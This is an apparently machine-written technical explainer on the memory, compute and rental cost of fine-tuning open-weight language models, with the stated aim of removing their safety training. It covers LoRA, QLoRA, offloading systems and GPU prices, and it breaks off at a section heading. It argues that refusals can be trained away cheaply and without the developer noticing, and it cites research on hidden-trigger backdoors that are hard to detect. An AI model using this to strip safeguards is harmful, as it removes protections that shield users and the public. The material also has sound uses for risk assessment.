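# The hardware needed to fine-tune open-weight language models or remove their safety training

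## What changing a model costs in memory, computation and money

A large language model is a program that continues text. It reads and writes in tokens, pieces of text that in English average about three-quarters of a word, and at each step it computes the probability of every possible next token. It does this using numbers called parameters, or weights. Training sets these numbers with an algorithm that compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over trillions of tokens. The models in use in 2026 have from under a billion to more than a trillion parameters.

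Developers of open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama family and OpenAI's gpt-oss, publish the parameters as a file that anyone can download, run and alter. Developers of other models keep the parameters on their own servers and sell access, so every request passes through machines they control.

Before release, most developers put a model through safety training, a late stage that teaches it to refuse harmful requests and behave within set limits. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same parameters as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, and an ordinary open-weight model has no separate safety component that the developer could lock. Anyone who has the weights can therefore train the model further (fine-tuning) to change how it refuses, or any other behavior. Some methods edit the weights directly, without further training.

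The developer of an open-weight model may not find out that someone has modified it, because the work happens on hardware that the user owns or rents and the weight file doesn't report back. A company that serves a closed model can monitor and filter traffic and close accounts, but these controls don't apply to downloaded weights.

If the altered copy surfaces later, anyone can compare its weights with the original's and see that they differ, but working out what the difference does is much harder. According to Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, such differences generally have no readable meaning, and the fine-tuning data is often unpublished. They made thousands of small modifications to open models, each of which caused the model to bring up a particular topic only when a message began with a secret code. A second model that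 tried to guess the topic from a modified model's answers to twenty ordinary questions scored 1.38 on a five-point scale. Their own method, an add-on trained on 4,660 modifications with known answers, scored 4.76, though an add-on trained for one kind of change was close to useless on another. Missing refusals are easier to detect than a hidden trigger because a handful of harmful requests would expose them, but the tester needs access to the altered copy.

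Secrecy, then, costs the modifier very little. What remains is the hardware bill.

### The memory account

Graphics processors (GPUs) do the arithmetic for language models, and a GPU runs at full speed only on data in its own memory. A top gaming card has 32 GB of it, and an H100, Nvidia's widely rented data-center GPU, has 80 GB. To run a model, that memory has to hold the weights, and their size follows from how many bits store each one. Eight bits make a byte, so:

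| Storage per parameter | Bytes | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 2 | 16 GB | 140 GB | 2,000 GB |
| 8 bits | 1 | 8 GB | 70 GB | 1,000 GB |
| 4 bits | 0.5 | 4 GB | 35 GB | 500 GB |

Moving down the table's rows means quantizing the model, or rounding each weight to one of fewer possible values (sixteen at 4 bits). Rounding reduces accuracy somewhat. Real formats need slightly more memory than the table gives because they also store scaling factors for small groups of weights. Running a model takes further memory for a cache of intermediate results, which grows with the length of the conversation, but for short texts the weights take up most of the memory.

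Training requires several more items in memory. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019), a Microsoft paper on fitting large models into limited memory, lists them for the usual setup, in which the arithmetic uses 16-bit numbers and an optimizer named Adam calculates how far to move each parameter. The right-hand column is for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Item | Bytes per parameter | GPT-2 |
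|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 3 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 3 GB |
| Copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 6 GB |
| Running average of the gradients, 32-bit | 4 | 6 GB |
| Running average of the squared gradients, 32-bit | 4 | 6 GB |
| Total | 16 | 24 GB |

A gradient is a number, one per parameter, that gives the direction and rate at which the error changes as that parameter increases. Adam keeps two running averages to smooth the gradients over many steps. It also needs a 32-bit copy of the parameters, because single updates are often so small that they would be lost to rounding in 16-bit. The two averages and the 32-bit copy are together called the optimizer state, and they take up 12 of the 16 bytes per parameter. A model whose 16-bit weights take 3 GB to store therefore needs at least 24 GB to train.

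Sixteen bytes per parameter is a long-standing convention. *ZeRO-Offload* (2021) gives the same total, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses it. *ZeRO-Infinity* (2021) gives 20 bytes because it also keeps the gradients in 32 bits. Some setups need less. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (2024) cites a comparison on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters in which full fine-tuning took about 60 GB, roughly half of the 112 GB that the convention predicts. The optimizer took about 25 GB of that, close to 4 bytes per parameter, which would fit an optimizer that keeps both running averages in 16 bits and has no 32-bit copy of the weights. It seems safest to treat 16 bytes as the standard figure and to expect some runs to need more memory and others less.

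Most of the memory that training adds is for the parameters being changed. The LoRA method freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices, so it needs gradients and optimizer state only for those matrices. QLoRA also stores the frozen weights in about 4 bits each. In the same Llama 2 comparison, LoRA needed about 23 GB and fitted on one 24 GB gaming card. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines, full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many accelerators as running the model, while LoRA needs only slightly more than running it.

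Activations are the intermediate results of the forward pass (the run from input to prediction), which the training software keeps to compute gradients. The memory they take can't be given as a per-parameter figure, because it depends on the shape of the model, the length of each text and the number of texts in a batch. For GPT-2, with 32 texts of about a thousand tokens each, Rajbhandari and colleagues put it at about 60 GB, two and a half times the total for all the items in the table. It is common to discard most activations and recompute them when needed, which cut the 60 GB to about 8 GB but took 33% more computation. Smaller batches also reduce this memory, and someone short of memory can process one text at a time and add up the gradients before each update.

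A training run that is estimated to only just fit on a card may well run out of memory because of two smaller effects. Software often gathers all gradients into one temporary buffer, which could take another 6 GB for GPT-2. Free memory can also end up in scattered pieces, none large enough for the next request. In extreme cases, the Microsoft team saw runs fail with over 30% of the memory still free.

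When training needs more memory than one GPU has, the model and its training state can be split across several. A trillion parameters at 16 bytes each need 16 terabytes, which the *ZeRO* paper's scheme would spread over 1,024 GPUs at 16 GB each. The cheaper option is offloading, which keeps part of the model or its training state in the computer's ordinary memory or on disk. In the typical setup described in *Systems for Parallel and Distributed Large-Model Deep Learning Training* (2023), the GPU holds the 16-bit weights, and ordinary memory holds the 32-bit copies and optimizer state. The computer's main processor calculates the updates and sends the new weights back to the GPU. Transferring the data slows training, and Rajbhandari and colleagues cite an earlier offloading system that spent up to half its training time on transfers.

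### Counting the computation

Computation is measured here in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and three rules cover nearly every case. In these rules, N is the number of parameters used to process each token.

A forward pass uses each of a model's N parameters in one multiplication and one addition per token, for a total of 2N FLOP per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gave the rule in this form.

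Training follows the forward pass with a backward pass, which carries the error from the output back through the layers. At each weight matrix, it computes a gradient for the weights, which is used to update them, and another for the matrix's inputs, which is needed to compute the gradients in the layer before. Each takes about as much computation as the forward pass, so full training takes 6N operations per token. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, estimated the model's training computation this way, and *CWM* (2025), Meta's report on an open-weight coding model, derives the same figure.

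Frozen weights need no gradients of their own, but training still has to compute gradients for the inputs, because trainable additions in earlier layers depend on them. That leaves about 4N operations per token, an approximation *DATE-LM* (2025) also uses. Thinking Machines give the exact count for a square matrix with n rows and n columns and an addition of width r. Full training takes 3n² multiply-adds per token, and training with frozen weights takes 2n² + 6nr. For n = 4,096 and r = 16, the ratio is 0.674. Freezing the weights can therefore cut the memory for gradients and optimizer state a hundredfold or more, but it saves only about a third of the arithmetic. *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs* (2026), on training with a phone's AI chip, shows that multiplications with the frozen weights make up most of the remaining work.

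Recomputing activations means running the forward pass a second time, which adds as much as 2N. Adding the full 2N increases the computation for full training by a third, matching the 33% above. With frozen weights, it increases the computation by half, which cancels the whole saving from freezing them.

Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on a million tokens of text (about 750,000 words) with its weights frozen takes 4 × 70 billion × 1 million = 2.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A well-used H100 GPU can sustain about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, roughly 40% of its theoretical peak. At that speed, the training would take 700 seconds, or about 12 minutes. The table shows the other cases at the same speed.

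| What happens to the million tokens | FLOP per token | Total FLOP | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass only | 2N | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 6 minutes |
| Training, weights frozen | 4N | 2.8 × 10¹⁷ | 12 minutes |
| Training, weights frozen, activations recomputed | 6N | 4.2 × 10¹⁷ | 17.5 minutes |
| Full training | 6N | 4.2 × 10¹⁷ | 17.5 minutes |
| Full training, activations recomputed | 8N | 5.6 × 10¹⁷ | 23 minutes |

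(One H100 could not hold this model at 16 bits, which takes 140 GB. Two of them would split the work and finish in half the time if the split were perfect, for the same number of GPU-hours.)

In these rules, N counts only active parameters. This matters for mixture-of-experts models, where each token passes through only a small part of the network. A model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, needs as much arithmetic as a 3-billion-parameter model but as much storage as a 30-billion-parameter one. The rules also leave out attention, the operation that relates each token to the ones before it, which takes more computation per token as the text gets longer. *CWM* gives the added computation per training token as six times the text length times the model's width times its number of layers. With 80 layers and a width of 8,192, typical dimensions for a 70-billion-parameter model,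 that adds about 4% to 6N for texts of 4,096 tokens. At 131,072 tokens it more than doubles the total. Fine-tuning mostly uses short texts, so the omission seldom matters here.

FLOP are also an imperfect guide to time, so GPU-hour estimates based on them are approximate. Ko (2025), in *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think*, timed three small models on an A100, the H100's predecessor, and found LoRA slower than full fine-tuning in most cases. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 512-token texts, the forward pass took 98 milliseconds with LoRA and 62 with full fine-tuning, and the backward pass took 124 and 115. Ko attributes this to the GPU handling the added matrices one after another, which in a small model causes a delay that outweighs the saved arithmetic. However, the survey that relayed the Llama 2 comparison reports that LoRA was 1.9 times faster, more than the factor of 1.5 possible under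 the rules. Ko tested nothing above 1.5 billion parameters in this comparison, so the result is weak evidence about the much larger models whose safety training is at issue.

### Why capacity usually runs out first

A GPU can limit a job in three ways. Its memory may be too small to hold the data (capacity), it may move data from memory to the arithmetic units too slowly (bandwidth), or the arithmetic units may be too slow.

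Memory bandwidth matters most when a model generates text, because the GPU has to read every active weight once to produce one token of one reply. Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* page lists 32 GB of memory on a 512-bit connection for the company's top gaming card, which works out at about 1.8 terabytes per second. An 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits occupies 16 GB, so reading the weights once takes about 9 milliseconds, which limits the card to about 110 tokens per second for a single reply. At a sustained 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the arithmetic for each token takes only a fifth of a millisecond. In training, the GPU reads a weight once and applies it to thousands of tokens in the batch, so arithmetic speed is the main limit.

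Slow arithmetic or slow memory makes a job take longer, but too little memory capacity prevents it from starting. In the 70-billion-parameter example, the computation would take 47 minutes on that gaming card at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The job still wouldn't fit, because the weights need 35 GB even at 4 bits, before any activations, and the card has 32 GB.

Offloading to ordinary memory eases this limit but makes the run slower. The link between a current GPU and ordinary memory carries about 64 GB per second in each direction, roughly a thirtieth of the speed of the gaming card's own memory, so moving weights across it at every step slows the run badly. Ordinary memory is also no longer cheap. TechSpot (2026), a hardware site that surveys prices in ten countries, found in July that DDR5, the standard type, had more than quadrupled in price over eight months.

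### Prices in late 2026

The same memory shortage has raised graphics card prices, especially for the RTX 5090. It launched at $1,999, according to Digital Citizen's *GPU prices keep rising in 2026* (2026). The lowest US price TechSpot found for one in stock was $2,500 in November 2025, $3,700 in April 2026 and $3,980 in July. Prices then rose faster. TechSpot's fourth-quarter update, *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), reports a 35% increase across graphics cards in three months, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* reports that the cheapest air-cooled versions sell for at least three times the list price. TechRadar's *Black Friday 2026 graphics card deals* (2026) lists one at a discounted price of $6,499.99. In Germany, Hardwareluxx's *GeForce RTX 5090* (2026) lists offers from €7,176 with tax on November 30, down from a peak above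 €8,000.

The RTX Pro 4500, a workstation card with a slower chip, was a cheaper way to get 32 GB of memory, at least in July, when TechSpot's survey listed it at around $3,100. The survey did not include a price for the 96 GB workstation card, the RTX PRO 6000.

Renting GPUs remains affordable. *GPU VRAM Requirements to Fine-Tune LLMs in 2026* (2026), a guide from the GPU rental company Spheron, lists the company's own hourly rates as of November 16.

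| Hardware | Memory | Purchase, late November 2026 | Rental per hour, Spheron, November 16, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090, gaming card | 32 GB | $6,500 (US, TechRadar); from €7,176 (Germany, Hardwareluxx) | $0.78 |
| RTX PRO 6000, workstation card | 96 GB | – | from $1.11 |
| H100, PCIe version | 80 GB | – | $2.60 or $2.98 |
| H100, SXM5 version | 80 GB | – | $2.98 |
| H200 | 141 GB | – | – |

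Spheron's guide gives two inconsistent figures for the PCIe version of the H100, which plugs into a standard slot. Its price tables don't list the H200, which combines the H100's processor with more and faster memory. An H200 would presumably rent for more, so $2.98 is better treated as a minimum price for it than as an estimate.

At $2.98 an hour, the 12 minutes of training in the worked example cost 58 cents. Downloading the 140 GB of weights over a gigabit connection would take about 19 minutes, longer than the training. Someone who bought the RTX 5090 at the Black Friday price would have to run it for about 8,300 hours, nearly a year of continuous use, before buying it became cheaper than renting the same card, even before counting electricity.

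These rates change quickly, and not always in the same direction. On July 1 Spheron charged $0.92 an hour for the RTX 5090, $2.01 for the PCIe H100 and $5.07 for the SXM5 H100. Four and a half months later, the SXM5 card cost 41% less and the PCIe card at least 29% more. A cost calculated from the table could be off by a factor of two within half a year, though the number of GPU-hours needed would stay the same.

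## Updating every parameter of an 8-billion and a 70-billion model

Full fine-tuning changes every parameter, so each one needs the 16 bytes of memory that Rajbhandari and colleagues counted. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs 128 GB, and one with 70 billion needs 1,120 GB, not including activations.

A 32 GB gaming card holds a quarter of the 128 GB that the 8-billion model needs before activations. One H200, with 141 GB, holds all of it and has 13 GB left for activations, which may not be enough. *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured peak of 175 GiB, or about 188 GB, for standard fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B. A smaller batch would lower that peak.

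Eight H200s have 1,128 GB of memory, 8 GB more than the 70-billion-parameter model needs. That leaves 1 GB per GPU for activations and buffers, so the run would almost certainly fail. Such a server would rent for at least $24 an hour at the minimum price assumed earlier, so someone who wants to train the larger model has good reason to look for savings first.

### Ways to shrink the bill

Most ways of saving memory use more of another resource. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that splitting the training state across GPUs requires more communication between them, recomputing activations requires more arithmetic, and offloading uses bandwidth on the link to ordinary memory. The table leaves out activations, which add to the memory needed in every row.

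| Method | Bytes per parameter | 8 billion | 70 billion | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 16 | 128 GB | 1,120 GB | – |
| State split across eight GPUs | 2 on each GPU | 16 GB each | 140 GB each | Traffic between GPUs |
| 8-bit optimizer states, compressed weights | 7 | 56 GB | 490 GB | Little, in published tests |
| The same, updating layer by layer | 5 | 40 GB | 350 GB | No adding up of gradients over batches |
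| Low-rank gradient projection (GaLore) | about 8 | about 67 GB | about 575 GB | Less exact updates |
| Forward passes only (MeZO) | 2 | 16 GB | 140 GB | Many more steps |

When several GPUs train one model, the simplest arrangement gives each GPU different texts to process and a full copy of the weights, gradients and optimizer state. *ZeRO* removes the duplicates in three stages. Splitting the 12 bytes of optimizer state across P GPUs leaves 4 + 12/P bytes per parameter on each GPU, splitting the gradients as well leaves 2 + 14/P, and splitting the weights too leaves 16/P. For the 8-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, the three stages require 44, 30 and 16 GB per GPU. The first two stages need no more communication than the simplest arrangement, and the third needs about 50% more. The total across all GPUs never falls below 16 bytes per parameter, so the method saves no memory on a single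 GPU.

**Smaller optimizer states.** Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues store Adam's two running averages in 8 bits each instead of 32. Simple rounding to 8 bits made training diverge, because most values lie close together and a few lie far out. They therefore spread the values more evenly before rounding, by applying 2x/(1+|x|) to the scaled average gradient and a square root to the average squared gradient.

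They also replace the 32-bit copy of the weights. Rounding a weight θ to a 16-bit value θ′ leaves an error of at most u/2, where u is the gap between neighboring 16-bit values. The size of θ′ already determines u, so one extra byte is enough to record where in that interval the error falls:

ρ = round(127 × (θ − θ′) / (u/2))

Together, θ′ and ρ give about 24 bits of precision in 3 bytes. With 16-bit gradients, the total is 7 bytes per parameter. In the Llama test, peak memory fell from 175 to 113 GiB, which fits on one H200. The researchers found no measurable loss of quality or speed. The 70-billion-parameter model would fit on four H200s instead of more than eight, with about 74 GB left for activations.

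The software can save another 2 bytes per parameter by updating each layer as soon as the backward pass has produced its gradient and discarding the gradient afterward. However, it then can't save activation memory by adding up gradients over several small batches. The remaining 40 GB still doesn't fit on a 32 GB card.

GaLore reduces the memory Adam needs by projecting each gradient into a smaller matrix. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the gradient is the same size, and GaLore multiplies it by a narrow matrix to reduce it to, say, 128 rows. Adam keeps its running averages only for this smaller version, and the software expands the resulting update back to full size. In this example, the averages shrink from 8 bytes per parameter to a quarter of a byte, plus an eighth of a byte for the projection matrix. Every weight still changes, unlike in LoRA. But each update omits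 the part of the gradient outside the chosen 128 directions, so the software has to choose new directions from time to time.

**Training without gradients.** MeZO, a method from 2023, needs no backward pass. It shifts all the weights θ slightly along a random direction z, measures the error L, shifts them the opposite way and measures again. The difference gives the slope along z:

g = [L(θ + εz) − L(θ − εz)] / 2ε

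Here ε is the size of the shift. The method then moves the weights along z in proportion to −g. It can regenerate z from a random seed instead of storing it, so training takes little more memory than running the model. Two forward passes take 4N operations per token, less than the 6N of ordinary training. But each step gives only one slope for the whole model, whereas a backward pass gives one for each of 8 billion parameters. MeZO therefore needs far more steps, and it works best on tasks close to what the model can already do.

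**Recomputing activations.** Among these methods, only MeZO greatly reduces the memory activations need. Recomputation also does, but large models still need a lot. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate that a GPT-style model with 100 billion parameters needs about 60 GB for the activations from 32 texts, even with recomputation. In models with large vocabularies, such as Llama 3.1, the output layer's scores for every possible next token can take more memory than all the earlier activations combined. In *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU*, Yang and Wen (2026) process these scores in small pieces, which cut the layer's memory by over 80% with no loss of accuracy or speed.

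### Full fine-tuning from ordinary memory

A single GPU can also update every weight of a model much larger than its memory. Several recent systems keep the weights and optimizer state in the computer's main memory and give the GPU only a layer or two at a time. During the forward pass, the system copies each layer's weights to the GPU shortly before the GPU needs them, then reuses the space for later layers. During the backward pass, it copies the layers in reverse order and moves their gradients to main memory. The CPU runs Adam on each finished layer while the GPU works on the next.

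With this method, adding layers barely affects GPU memory use. In *MegaTrain*, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) increased a model from 28 to 180 layers, or from 7.6 to 43 billion parameters, and allocated GPU memory stayed at 3.83 GB. Speed fell by about a fifth, and ordinary memory use rose to 418 GB.

The difficulty is keeping the GPU busy. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SlideDP*, approximate the time for one training step as

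T ≈ max(C, H) + E

where C is the GPU's computing time, H is the time taken by the slowest part of the transfers and processor work, and E covers delays that overlapping can't hide. C grows with the number of tokens in the batch. H hardly does, because the weights and gradients are the same size however much text the GPU processes.

A fourth-generation PCIe slot carries 26 GB per second, according to Yuan and colleagues. At that rate, sending the 16 GB of weights of an 8-billion-parameter model to the GPU twice per step takes 1.2 seconds, while the gradients travel the other way. In that time, a GPU that sustains 10¹⁴ FLOP per second can train on about 1,900 tokens while recomputing activations. With a smaller batch, the GPU is idle for part of each step because the transfer takes longer than the computation.

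On a desktop computer, the processor's share of the work can take even longer. Yang and Wen timed a 14-billion-parameter model on an RTX 4090, a 24 GB gaming card. Sending one layer's gradients to ordinary memory took 22 milliseconds, and updating the layer on the processor took 175. Over 48 layers, these take about 9.5 seconds per step, so training on one 1,024-token text at a time would process only about 110 tokens per second. With a batch of 32 texts, the GPU's backward pass took 340 milliseconds per layer, long enough for the transfer and update to finish in the meantime, and the GPU was busy 97% of the time.

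A faster CPU doesn't help much, because Adam does little arithmetic on each number it reads. On one server, Yang and colleagues doubled the CPU cores running the SlideDP update from 16 to 32 and gained at most 10%. Running Adam on the GPU would avoid this bottleneck, but the optimizer state would have to cross the link in both directions. Yuan and colleagues estimate that this would move four times as much data as running the update on the CPU.

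Their tests on two older cards, in the same computer with 251 GB of ordinary memory, fit this account. The RTX A6000 has only 9% more peak arithmetic speed than the RTX 3090 but twice the link speed, and it trained a 7-billion-parameter model 59% faster and a 14-billion one 88% faster. The A6000 also has twice the memory and could run larger batches, so link speed may not explain the whole difference. *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025) also compares the RTX 5060 Ti, a mid-range gaming card, with the RTX 4090, which has the same link bandwidth but about three times the arithmetic speed. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the 5060 Ti reached 70% of its possible speed and the 4090 reached 61%.

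The link is a bigger problem for mixture-of-experts models, because all the weights have to cross it even though each token uses only a few of them. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *OOM*, trained one with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on four H100s. Keeping part of the training state on the GPUs cut the time per step from 8.48 to 5.02 seconds without changing the computation. The same system also trained a 122-billion-parameter model.

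The table gives speeds for full fine-tuning with these systems.

| Source | GPU | Ordinary memory | Parameters | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schultheis and Alistarh | RTX 5060 Ti, 16 GB | about 54 GB used | 7 billion | 1,400 |
| Schultheis and Alistarh | RTX 4090, 24 GB | – | 14 billion | 2,000 |
| Schultheis and Alistarh | Four RTX 4090 | – | 32 billion | 3,400 |
| Yuan and colleagues | RTX 3090, 24 GB | 57 GB used | 7 billion | 768 |
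| Yuan and colleagues | RTX 3090, 24 GB | 104 GB used | 14 billion | 341 |
| Yuan and colleagues | RTX A6000, 48 GB | 104 GB used | 14 billion | 641 |
| Yang and colleagues, SlideDP | Four RTX 4090 | 1 TiB installed | 8 billion | 9,810 |
| Yang and colleagues, SlideDP | Four RTX 4090 | 1 TiB installed | 72 billion | about 550 |
| Yang and colleagues, OOM | Four H100 | – | 35 billion (3 billion active) | about 26,000 |

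(The figure of 550 follows from a reported 2.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and the figure of 26,000 from the step time and batch size.)

These rows shouldn't be read as a ranking, because the systems differ in numerical precision, text length and batch size. Schultheis and Alistarh do most of the arithmetic in 8 bits and keep the weights and both running averages in 16, so their system needs far less than 16 bytes per parameter. Claims that one system outperforms another also need some caution, because each team ran its competitors' software itself. On one A100, Yuan and colleagues found MegaTrain 3.6 to 12 times as fast as an older offloading method. On four H100s, SlideDP was 1.46 times as fast as a system from the same older family and 1.59 times as fast as MegaTrain. That would make MegaTrain slightly slower than the older system, although the batch sizes in the two comparisons differed somewhat.

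### How much ordinary memory to plan for

The memory figures for MegaTrain look too low. Yuan and colleagues count 12 bytes per parameter, leaving out the 32-bit copy of the weights. At that rate, their 7-billion-parameter model would need at least 91 GB, but they report 57 GB. When Yang and colleagues ran MegaTrain on an 8-billion-parameter model with four GPUs, it used 211 to 212 GiB. SlideDP used 106 to 109 GiB, or about 14 bytes per parameter.

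Yang and Wen's system, SlideFormer, keeps the 32-bit weights and both running averages in ordinary memory, and shares small buffers between layers for the rest. This takes a little over 12 bytes per parameter, or about 100 GB for 8 billion parameters. That is consistent with their report that a PC with 128 GB of memory and an RTX 4080, a 16 GB gaming card, can fully fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B with almost no loss of speed.

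They also report that a PC with 256 GB of memory can train models of up to 24 billion parameters at full speed, and up to 90 billion with part of the state on solid-state drives. These sizes are hard to reconcile with the design, because 24 billion parameters at 12 bytes each need 288 GB, and the 32-bit weights of a 90-billion-parameter model, which the design keeps off the drives, need 360 GB. It seems safer to treat both sizes as upper limits. In Yang and Wen's tests, moving everything they could to drives reduced the use of ordinary memory by 60–80% but also reduced training speed by 30–50%.

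At 12 bytes each, 70 billion parameters take up 840 GB of memory, which generally requires a server. Yuan and colleagues trained models with 72 and 120 billion parameters on a single H200 in a machine with 1.5 TB of memory. They put server memory at $5 to $12 per GB, so 840 GB would cost roughly $4,200 to $10,100. Prices have risen this year, so the cost is probably higher now.

The computation costs little on such a machine. SlideDP sustained at least 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on four H100s for models of up to 72 billion parameters. At that rate, training on a million tokens would take about four minutes and cost about 80 cents at $2.98 per GPU-hour, excluding the time to load and save the model.

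### When full fine-tuning is worth its cost

Full fine-tuning makes the most sense when someone has a lot of data and wants the model to learn something substantial, such as a new language or a technical field. To justify their system, Yang and Wen cite earlier studies in which LoRA fell short on demanding tasks, but they did not test this themselves. In MegaTrain's accuracy test, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 276,500 math problems went from 33% to 89% correct on held-out problems.

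Schultheis and Alistarh's results show the difference between learning a skill and learning when to use it. They trained two models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters had seen little math, and its score rose from 6% to about 36%. Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters rose from 14% to 80%, but before fine-tuning it already scored 84% when the prompt included five worked examples, and training did not noticeably improve that score. Qwen could already solve the problems, and fine-tuning mainly taught it to do so without examples.

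A small behavioral change, such as a different tone or fewer refusals, resembles the Qwen case, since the model already has the knowledge and training changes when it uses that knowledge. For such changes, LoRA usually gives about the same result as full fine-tuning with far less memory. It also produces a small file, whereas a fully fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 GB, and a checkpoint for resuming training takes about 840 GB at the standard 12 bytes per parameter.

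The speeds above also depend on large batches, which require more text than an individual is likely to have. Yuan and colleagues used about 25,000 tokens per update for the 14-billion-parameter model on the RTX 3090, and Schultheis and Alistarh used about 500,000. A dataset of a million tokens would give 40 updates at 25,000 tokens each, or two at 500,000. Someone with a small dataset would need smaller batches to get enough updates, and the GPU would then spend much of its time waiting for the rest of the computer.

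## Fine-tuning a 7- to 120-billion-parameter model on one GPU

With LoRA or QLoRA, a single GPU can fine-tune models of 7 to 120 billion parameters without the constant data transfers to and from the computer's main memory that slow full fine-tuning on small datasets.

### What LoRA trains

A language model consists mainly of large matrices of weights. For each matrix W that the user wants to adapt, LoRA freezes W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

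W′ = W + γBA

The constant γ sets the strength of the addition. W is a d × k matrix, B is d × r, and A is r × k, where r is the rank, so BA has the same shape as W. Training changes only B and A, which together contain r(d + k) numbers, compared with dk in W.

A typical 70-billion-parameter model contains matrices of 8,192 by 8,192, or 67,108,864 numbers each. At rank 16, B and A together contain 16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 262,144 numbers, 256 times fewer. Full fine-tuning can change each row of W independently, but this method is less flexible because every row of BA is a mixture of the same 16 rows of A. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before until training changes B.

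The table applies the 16-byte account to this one matrix.

| Item | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights, 16-bit | 134 MB | 134 MB |
| B and A, 16-bit | – | 0.5 MB |
| Gradients | 134 MB | 0.5 MB |
| Optimizer state | 805 MB | 3 MB |
| Total | 1,074 MB | 138 MB |

LoRA nearly eliminates the memory needed for gradients and optimizer state, and the frozen weights take up 97% of the memory that remains. The proportions are similar for a whole model. Adapting every matrix of Llama 3.1 8B at rank 256 trains 0.70 billion parameters, according to Thinking Machines, so rank 16 would train about 44 million. At 16 bytes each, these need 0.7 GB, compared with 16 GB for the frozen weights. The trained parameters, called an adapter, fit in a file of about 90 MB.

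Activations also remain, and they can take far more memory than the adapters. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) measured this in *QLoRA* on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on one text at a time. The adapters took up 26 MB, while the gradients for their inputs took up 567 MB. Recomputing activations cut the 567 MB to about 18 MB per text. On an ordinary model, recomputation therefore saves a lot of memory, but choosing a lower rank saves very little.

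### How QLoRA compresses the frozen weights

Training doesn't change the frozen weights, so they don't need enough precision to record small updates. QLoRA stores them in about 4 bits each.

To store weights in **4-bit NormalFloat**, the software splits them into blocks of 64 and divides each weight by the largest absolute value in its block, which puts them all between −1 and 1. It then rounds each result to the nearest of sixteen fixed levels and stores that level's number, which takes 4 bits. An unusually large weight forces the others in its block into a few levels near zero, so small blocks limit how many weights lose precision.

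Evenly spaced levels would waste some of the sixteen, because trained weights roughly follow a bell curve around zero and few of them lie near the ends. NormalFloat spaces the levels so that each one covers about the same share of a normal distribution. For k bits, the levels are

q<sub>i</sub> = ½ [Q(i / (2<sup>k</sup> + 1)) + Q((i + 1) / (2<sup>k</sup> + 1))]

where Q(p) is the value below which a share p of the distribution lies. The software rescales the levels to run from −1 to 1, and a small adjustment makes one of them exactly zero. Dettmers and colleagues found this format clearly more accurate than ordinary 4-bit integers or 4-bit floating-point numbers.

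**Double quantization.** Each block also needs a scaling constant, and one 32-bit constant per 64 weights adds 0.5 bits per parameter. QLoRA instead stores each constant in 8 bits, with one 32-bit constant for every 256 of them, which reduces the overhead to 8/64 + 32/(64 × 256) = 0.127 bits per parameter. This saves 0.373 bits per parameter, or about 3 GB for a model with 65 billion parameters.

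**Paged optimizers** prevent a crash when a batch with unusually long texts briefly needs more memory than the GPU has. They move the optimizer state to ordinary memory and bring it back when the next update needs it. Dettmers and colleagues call paging critical for fitting the largest models, although they didn't measure how often it happens. Paging didn't slow down training of a 65-billion-parameter model with a batch of 16 texts.

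**Gradients through frozen weights.** When the forward pass reaches a layer, the software expands the layer's 4-bit weights to 16 bits, multiplies the layer's inputs by them, and discards the expanded copy. The backward pass expands the weights again because it needs them to compute the gradient for the layer's inputs. It uses that gradient to update B and A and leaves the 4-bit weights unchanged.

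*ModuLoRA* (Yin, Dong and colleagues, 2023) explains why the second expansion is necessary. Ordinary training software would keep every expanded matrix from the forward pass, so the whole 16-bit model would be in memory by the end, cancelling the memory saving. If the software expands each matrix twice instead, the GPU never needs to hold more than one expanded matrix at a time. The 8,192-by-8,192 matrix takes up 35 MB in storage and another 134 MB only while the GPU is using it.

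This makes QLoRA slower. Islam (2026), in *AQLoRA*, timed five models of up to 7 billion parameters and found 16-bit LoRA 17% to 42% faster than QLoRA, and 22% faster on the 7-billion-parameter model. Islam's method leaves a fifth of the layers uncompressed, which made training about 5% faster and took 0.5 GiB more memory at 7 billion parameters. A random selection of layers of the same size did about as well, though Islam had expected the choice of layers to matter.

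The compression reduces accuracy very little. Islam's 7-billion-parameter model scored 89.0% on commonsense reasoning tests with 16-bit LoRA and 88.8% with QLoRA.

### Recomputing the 2023 result

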